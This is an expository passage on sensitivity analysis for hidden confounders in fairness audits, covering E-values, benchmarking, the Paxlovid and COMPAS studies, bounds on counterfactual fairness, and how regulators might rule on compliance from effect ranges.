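Without a record of socioeconomic background (S), an auditor could conclude only that living in the first lender's flagged district changes the risk of default by somewhere between −44 and +56 percentage points. Sensitivity analysis narrows this range by assuming a limit on how strong the hidden confounder is. A stricter limit narrows the range more but is harder to defend. The auditor then raises the limit step by step to find out when the conclusion fails.

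The approach comes from the debate over smoking. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues considered whether some hidden trait could make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. They calculated how strong such a trait would have to be to explain the association between smoking and lung cancer.

### The E-value

In the lender's district, 26% of applicants default, compared with 14% elsewhere, so the risk ratio is 0.26/0.14 = 1.86. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, describe the strength of a hidden confounder with two more ratios. The ratio g compares how common the hidden factor is in the district and elsewhere. The ratio h compares the risk of default for people with and without the factor who live in the same place. Ding and VanderWeele prove that confounding can inflate the risk ratio by at most

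g × h / (g + h − 1)

which they call the bounding factor. In the worst case, everyone in the district has the hidden factor, and so does one person in g elsewhere. If the district itself has no effect, the risk ratio is then h divided by (h/g + 1 − 1/g), which simplifies to the formula.

For the lender, 80% of applicants in the district grew up poor, compared with 20% elsewhere, so g is 4. A poor background raises the risk from 10% to 30%, so h is 3. The bounding factor is 4 × 3 / (4 + 3 − 1) = 2.0. This is more than 1.86, so background is strong enough to explain the whole difference.

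Even if background is strong enough, that doesn't prove it is the explanation, because the two ratios leave out how common poverty is. If 40% of the district's applicants and 10% of the others had grown up poor, g would still be 4. But background would account for a risk ratio of only 1.5, and the district itself would still multiply the risk by 1.24.

An auditor who has no idea of g and h can try a series of limits:

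| Largest value allowed for both g and h | Bounding factor | Smallest possible true risk ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.03 |
| 3.12 | 1.86 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.29 | 0.81 |

The conclusion that the district raises risk fails at 3.12. VanderWeele and Ding later named this number the E-value. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.86 + √(1.86 × 0.86) = 3.1

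If one of the two ratios is smaller than the E-value, the other has to be larger. Since a poor background triples the risk of default, it would have to be at least 3.25 times as common in the district to explain the whole difference.

The lender's 1,000 applications are only a sample, so *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends also calculating an E-value for the confidence interval. The 95% interval for the lender's risk ratio runs from 1.43 to 2.41, and the lower end has an E-value of 2.2. A hidden factor with both ratios at 2.2 would therefore be enough to make the data consistent with no effect.

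Logistic regression gives a lender odds ratios instead of risk ratios. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* suggests using the square root of the odds ratio as an approximate risk ratio when the outcome affects at least 15% of people. The lender's odds ratio is 2.16, which gives an E-value of 2.3 instead of the 3.1 calculated from the default rates. An auditor who has the default rates should therefore use them directly.

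Ding and VanderWeele extend their result to other outcomes, including amounts of money, so it also applies to the FTC's study of car insurance. After the agency added its controls, customers in the lowest tenth of credit scores still had 2.10 times the bodily-injury risk of those in the highest tenth. The E-value is 3.6. Even if growing up poor were ten times as common in the lowest tenth as in the highest, it would have to multiply claims by at least 2.4, a very strong effect, to explain the whole remaining difference.

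### Comparing hidden background with recorded facts

An E-value of 3.1 is hard to judge without something to compare it with. The guidelines advise researchers to name the hidden confounders they have in mind and to benchmark the E-value, which means comparing it with the associations of recorded variables or with earlier studies that measured the confounder.

Benchmarking works badly if the hidden confounder is stronger than any recorded one. A lender's records reflect what it chose to ask, and few lenders ask about childhood. Suppose the strongest recorded confounder is age, and applicants under 25 are 1.3 times as common in the district and 1.5 times as likely to default. These ratios give a bounding factor of only 1.08. An auditor who assumes that nothing hidden could be much stronger than age might then mistakenly conclude that the district causes defaults.

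Even a recorded measure of background can be a misleading benchmark. The deprivation marker in the previous section was right for 80% of people. It labels 68% of the district's applicants and 32% of other applicants as poor, a ratio of 2.1, and people it labels as poor default at most 1.8 times as often as their neighbours. If a hidden factor were this strong, the district's true risk ratio would be at least 1.42, but it is actually 1. Errors in the marker weaken its associations with both district and default, so true background is a stronger confounder than the marker. Surveying some applicants about their parents' jobs would give a better benchmark.

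### Who got Paxlovid

Byun and colleagues used benchmarking in an audit of Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug. They wanted to know whether patients who would have died without the drug were equally likely to get it whatever their race. They studied patients who were eligible for the drug and not in hospital, using a US database of more than 7 million confirmed COVID-19 patients.

Their method of bounding treatment rates without assuming any limit on confounding gave no useful answer here, because few of these patients would have died without treatment. Suppose one of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 20 of the 100. That one patient may or may not be among the 20, so the treatment rate for patients who would die could be anything from 0 to 100%.

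Byun and colleagues therefore assumed that, among patients with identical records, the likelihood of getting the drug differs by at most a factor of γ between those who would die untreated and those who would survive untreated. If γ is 1, doctors know nothing relevant beyond the records.

The range of possible treatment rates for Black patients lay entirely below the range for White patients for γ up to 1.11, and entirely below the range for Asian patients for γ up to 1.21. For comparison, a diagnosis of diabetes, a well-known risk factor, changed the chance of treatment among otherwise similar patients by a ratio of at most 1.09. The researchers concluded that no hidden factor with less influence on treatment than diabetes could explain the disparities.

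The margin between 1.09 and 1.11 is very small, so the Black–White result depends heavily on whether diabetes is the right comparison. Byun and colleagues mention that patients' financial means, which are not in the records, could affect treatment. Money affects whether a patient can see a doctor within a few days of falling ill, and could easily matter more than diabetes. The margin is larger in the comparison with Asian patients.

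### Hidden causes in tests of fairness

Researchers have also adapted sensitivity analysis to formal fairness standards. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) started with a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and admissions test scores. They fed it only the part of each input that race didn't explain, which makes the model counterfactually fair if their causal graph is right. They then supposed that a hidden factor gives these unexplained parts a correlation of p. For each value of p, they refitted the graph's equations, worked out what earlier grades and test scores each student would have had with a different race, and measured how much the predicted grade changed.

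Unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from zero, then changed little between 0.1 and 0.9. The researchers suspect that the initial rise came from a slight error in the model rather than from confounding. They found a similar pattern in the 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where they predicted health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation. Three inputs give three correlations, so they used an optimisation program to find the worst combination within each limit.

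In both datasets, the fair predictor's measured unfairness stayed below that of ordinary predictors trained with and without race. But the figures aren't really comparable, because Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, not by changing anyone's race. Their hidden factor can connect the inputs with each other but not with race, so it can't represent family poverty in most audits, because poverty is more common in some racial groups than in others.

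Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, allow hidden causes linked to the protected attribute (A). They calculate the widest possible ranges for the direct, indirect and spurious effects under a limit called Γ. For a binary attribute, Γ limits how much the hidden factor can change the odds of having it.

The disability audit shows how large Γ might need to be. Of its 1,000 applicants, 400 had the disability, so the odds of having it were 400 to 600, or 0.67. The odds were 1.5 among applicants from poor backgrounds and 0.25 among the others, so background changed the odds by a factor of up to 2.67.

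Suppose the auditor had no record of background and ignored work records. The lender refused 47.5% of people with the disability and 26% of the others. With Γ at 1.5 and a hidden factor at work, the lender might have refused up to 1.5 × 26% = 39% of the first group even if they had never developed the disability. The disability would then have raised their refusal rate by at least 8.5 percentage points.

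| Γ | Effect of the disability on refusals, for people who have it |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 21.5 points |
| 1.5 | 8.5 to 30.2 points |
| 1.83 | 0 to 33.3 points |
| 2.67 | −21.8 to 37.8 points |

The true effect is 9 points. The last range is wide partly because Γ limits only the link between the hidden factor and the disability, so the factor could affect refusals as strongly as the data allow.

Schröder and colleagues also train models to keep the worst-case effects small. On simulated data with a hidden cause, the direct effect was 0.06 to 0.14 in an ordinary model, 0.05 to 0.06 in a model trained to be fair on the assumption of no hidden causes, and 0.00 to 0.01 in theirs. They then used a survey of US prisoners to predict sentences for drug offenders. The ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, and theirs predicted similar lengths for all groups. Nobody knows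 the true effects in the prison data, so only the simulation tests whether the method works.

Fairness measures that use no causal graph can be just as sensitive to bad data. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 standard datasets for distorted labels, missing groups of people, and organisational policies that affect the outcome, such as the interest rate a bank charges. All had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. One model was trained on US census records to satisfy equalized odds. If 5% of labels were wrong and 5% of the population were missing, its worst-case violation of equalized odds would be as large as the measure allows.

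Demographic parity was the most robust measure because it compares decisions without using the label. Predictive parity was the least robust. For a lender, it means equal repayment rates among the people approved in each group. Label errors matter a lot when the outcome is rare. If 50 of 1,000 borrowers default, for example, an error rate of 5% means that the lender has misrecorded as many people as defaulted. Fawkes and colleagues did not study hidden background, so an auditor would have to add that uncertainty to the uncertainty they measured.

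### COMPAS scores

In October 2025, Rho and colleagues studied the effects of race, age and sex on COMPAS risk scores without assuming any limit on the strength of hidden causes. The causal graph determines which variables can share a hidden cause, and their method also allows for uncertainty about the graph.

The method first runs the discovery algorithm FCI to find the graphs that fit the data. The auditor removes any that contradict established facts, such as the order of events. For each remaining graph, a program repeatedly draws a possible distribution of the hidden causes and rules for how each variable responds to its causes that together fit the records. Each draw gives one value for the effect. The program pools the values from all the graphs, drops the lowest and highest 2.5%, and reports the range of the rest. In a test on 50,000 simulated records, the ranges for the direct, indirect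 and spurious effects all contained the true values.

For COMPAS, Rho and colleagues reduced every variable to two values. A high score meant more than 5 out of 10, and a long record meant more than two prior offences. After applying their background knowledge, they used a single graph for each attribute, so the published ranges do not cover all the graphs the data allow. The table gives their results in percentage points, with signs chosen so the three effects add up to the raw gap.

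| Comparison | Raw gap in high scores | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black defendants and all others | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Over 30 and under 30 | −20.2 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
| Men and women | 6.3 | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

The zeros arise because the graphs have no causal path from race to the score and no direct arrow from sex to the score. COMPAS therefore passes Kusner and colleagues' test of counterfactual fairness for race, even though Black defendants are much more likely to get a high score.

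Rho and colleagues argue that this spurious effect is still unfair. Their example of a hidden cause is the defendant's zip code, which an algorithm could use as an input or infer from other inputs. Family poverty could be another. But the range of 23.5 to 27.7 points covers all hidden causes together, so an auditor can't tell from it how much is due to poverty and how much to policing.

The evidence on age is mixed. In the table, the range for the direct effect excludes zero, and Rho and colleagues conclude that being over 30 lowers the score directly. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a range of −23.5 to +0.1 points, which just includes zero. Their average over all defendants ranges from −0.4 to +9.8 points, which is mostly positive. The figures in the table apply to people over 30, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between groups, but the direction of the effect is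 still in doubt.

For sex, the average indirect effect could be zero, but an auditor who looked only at the average would have missed opposite effects among women with different records. Being male would have raised the chance of a high score by 7.9 to 47.4 percentage points for women charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two prior offences, and lowered it by 2.0 to 40.8 points for women charged with a felony who had more than two.

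None of these ranges is a worst-case bound, because the method discards 5% of the sampled values. Which values it discards depends partly on the distribution the program starts from, and more data won't remove this dependence when the effect isn't identified. Rho and colleagues suggest using the lowest and highest sampled values to approximate the worst case.

This matters even more with many graphs, because the method gives each graph equal weight. Suppose 50 graphs are consistent with the data, and the direct effect is 20 points in one and zero in the rest. That one graph supplies 2% of the sampled values. The method discards all of them and reports a direct effect of exactly zero. An auditor should therefore report the range for each graph as well as the pooled range.

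### Limiting the number of people affected

Duarte's method, published in November 2026, extends optimisation software that Fawkes and colleagues also used. The method limits how many people confounding may affect, but not how strongly it affects them. It divides the population into two parts, one with no confounding and one where confounding can take any form. The auditor increases the size of the second part until the sign of the effect becomes uncertain.

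Duarte applied this to a survey of 13,229 people about Brexit. Respondents with an undergraduate degree were 10.3 percentage points less likely to support leaving the European Union than those whose education ended with A-levels, the exams at the end of school. With no limit on confounding, the effect of the degree could be anywhere from −56.8 to +43.2 points. The effect is certain to be negative only if less than about 6.5% of the population is confounded.

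The same formulas give about 7% for the lender's district. To see why, suppose 70 of the 130 district residents who defaulted would have defaulted wherever they lived. Without them, 60 of the remaining 430 residents defaulted. That is 14%, the same rate as elsewhere, so the district would have no effect on anyone.

In the lender's example, background affects everyone's risk and explains the entire gap, yet the data still fit a mixture in which only 7% of applicants are confounded. Duarte notes that the two parts of the mixture need not match any observable groups. No one could therefore find and count the 7%, which makes it difficult to judge whether that share is large or small, even though a percentage sounds easier to understand than an E-value.

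### Compliance rulings based on a range

Regulators usually need a yes-or-no answer on compliance. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes basing that answer on a range of results for different strengths of confounding. An institution would publish its causal graph before using a system and mark which paths from the protected attribute are forbidden. The auditor would then calculate the "causal harm rate", the share of people whose decision would change if the attribute changed along the forbidden paths alone. The paper's threshold for non-compliance is 0.05.

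To allow for hidden causes, the auditor adds an invented confounder to the model at four strengths from 0 to 1.5, recalculates the harm rate each time, and reports all the results. If the lower end of the harm rate's confidence interval stays above 0.05 at all four strengths, the system is non-compliant.

Kareem and Çeliktaş tried this on 10,000 invented loan applicants, whose characteristics matched totals published by the Palestine Monetary Authority. When they built direct discrimination by gender into the data, the harm rate was 0.43, and its lower limit was still about 0.21 under the strongest confounding. In a standard set of 1,000 German credit records, with a forbidden direct path from sex to the decision, the harm rate was 0.204 and the lower limit never fell below 0.172.

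These results are weaker support for a ruling than they look. Kareem and Çeliktaş do not compare the strength of 1.5 with that of any recorded variable, so a regulator can't tell whether real background would be stronger. Another of their tests, meant to detect age acting as a proxy for gender, is hard to interpret because their equations generate age without reference to gender.

An incorrect graph is a greater risk than unobserved background. When Kareem and Çeliktaş omitted the arrow from gender to the decision, the harm rate for the same discriminatory system fell from 0.43 to 0.012. An institution that publishes its own graph could pass by omitting an arrow, and testing for hypothetical confounding, however strong, would not reveal the omission. Kareem and Çeliktaş recommend having experts check the graph. A regulator could also require results for a second graph, drawn by someone outside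 the institution.

### Why a range that includes zero doesn't clear a system

A range that excludes zero supports a finding of unfairness, because some effect remains under every hidden confounder up to the stated limit. An organisation that disputes the finding has to argue that the graph is wrong or that a stronger confounder exists, and in the second case it should be able to say what the confounder is.

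A range that includes zero is consistent with no effect, but also with every other value in it. In the disability audit, the range at a realistic limit was −21.8 to 37.8 points. The disability actually added 9 points to the refusal rate, so a lender that cited this range as proof of fairness would be wrong. An organisation can produce such a range by keeping poor records. If it never asks about parents' jobs, the auditor has to allow for stronger hidden confounding, and the range gets wider.

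Clearing a system requires the whole range to lie within some tolerance that people have agreed to accept. Huang and Hooker's test for Illinois insurers worked this way, since each company had to show that its price gap was small. Applied to the causal harm rate, with its threshold of 0.05, the rule gives three possible rulings. The ranges in this table are invented:

| Range of the harm rate across all strengths of confounding | Ruling |
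| --- | --- |
| 0.08 to 0.20 | non-compliant |
| 0.02 to 0.12 | undecided |
| 0.00 to 0.03 | compliant |

The middle ruling will probably be common in audits of socioeconomic background, because background is a strong confounder and organisations seldom record it. A regulator then has to either decide who bears the burden of proof or order the organisation to collect better data.

Zanna and colleagues feared that organisations could exploit uncertainty about the graph. Organisations could exploit the limit on confounding in the same way, by arguing for a high limit to escape a finding or a low one to get a certificate. A regulator can prevent this by setting the limit, and specifying what evidence would justify changing it, before anyone runs the analysis.
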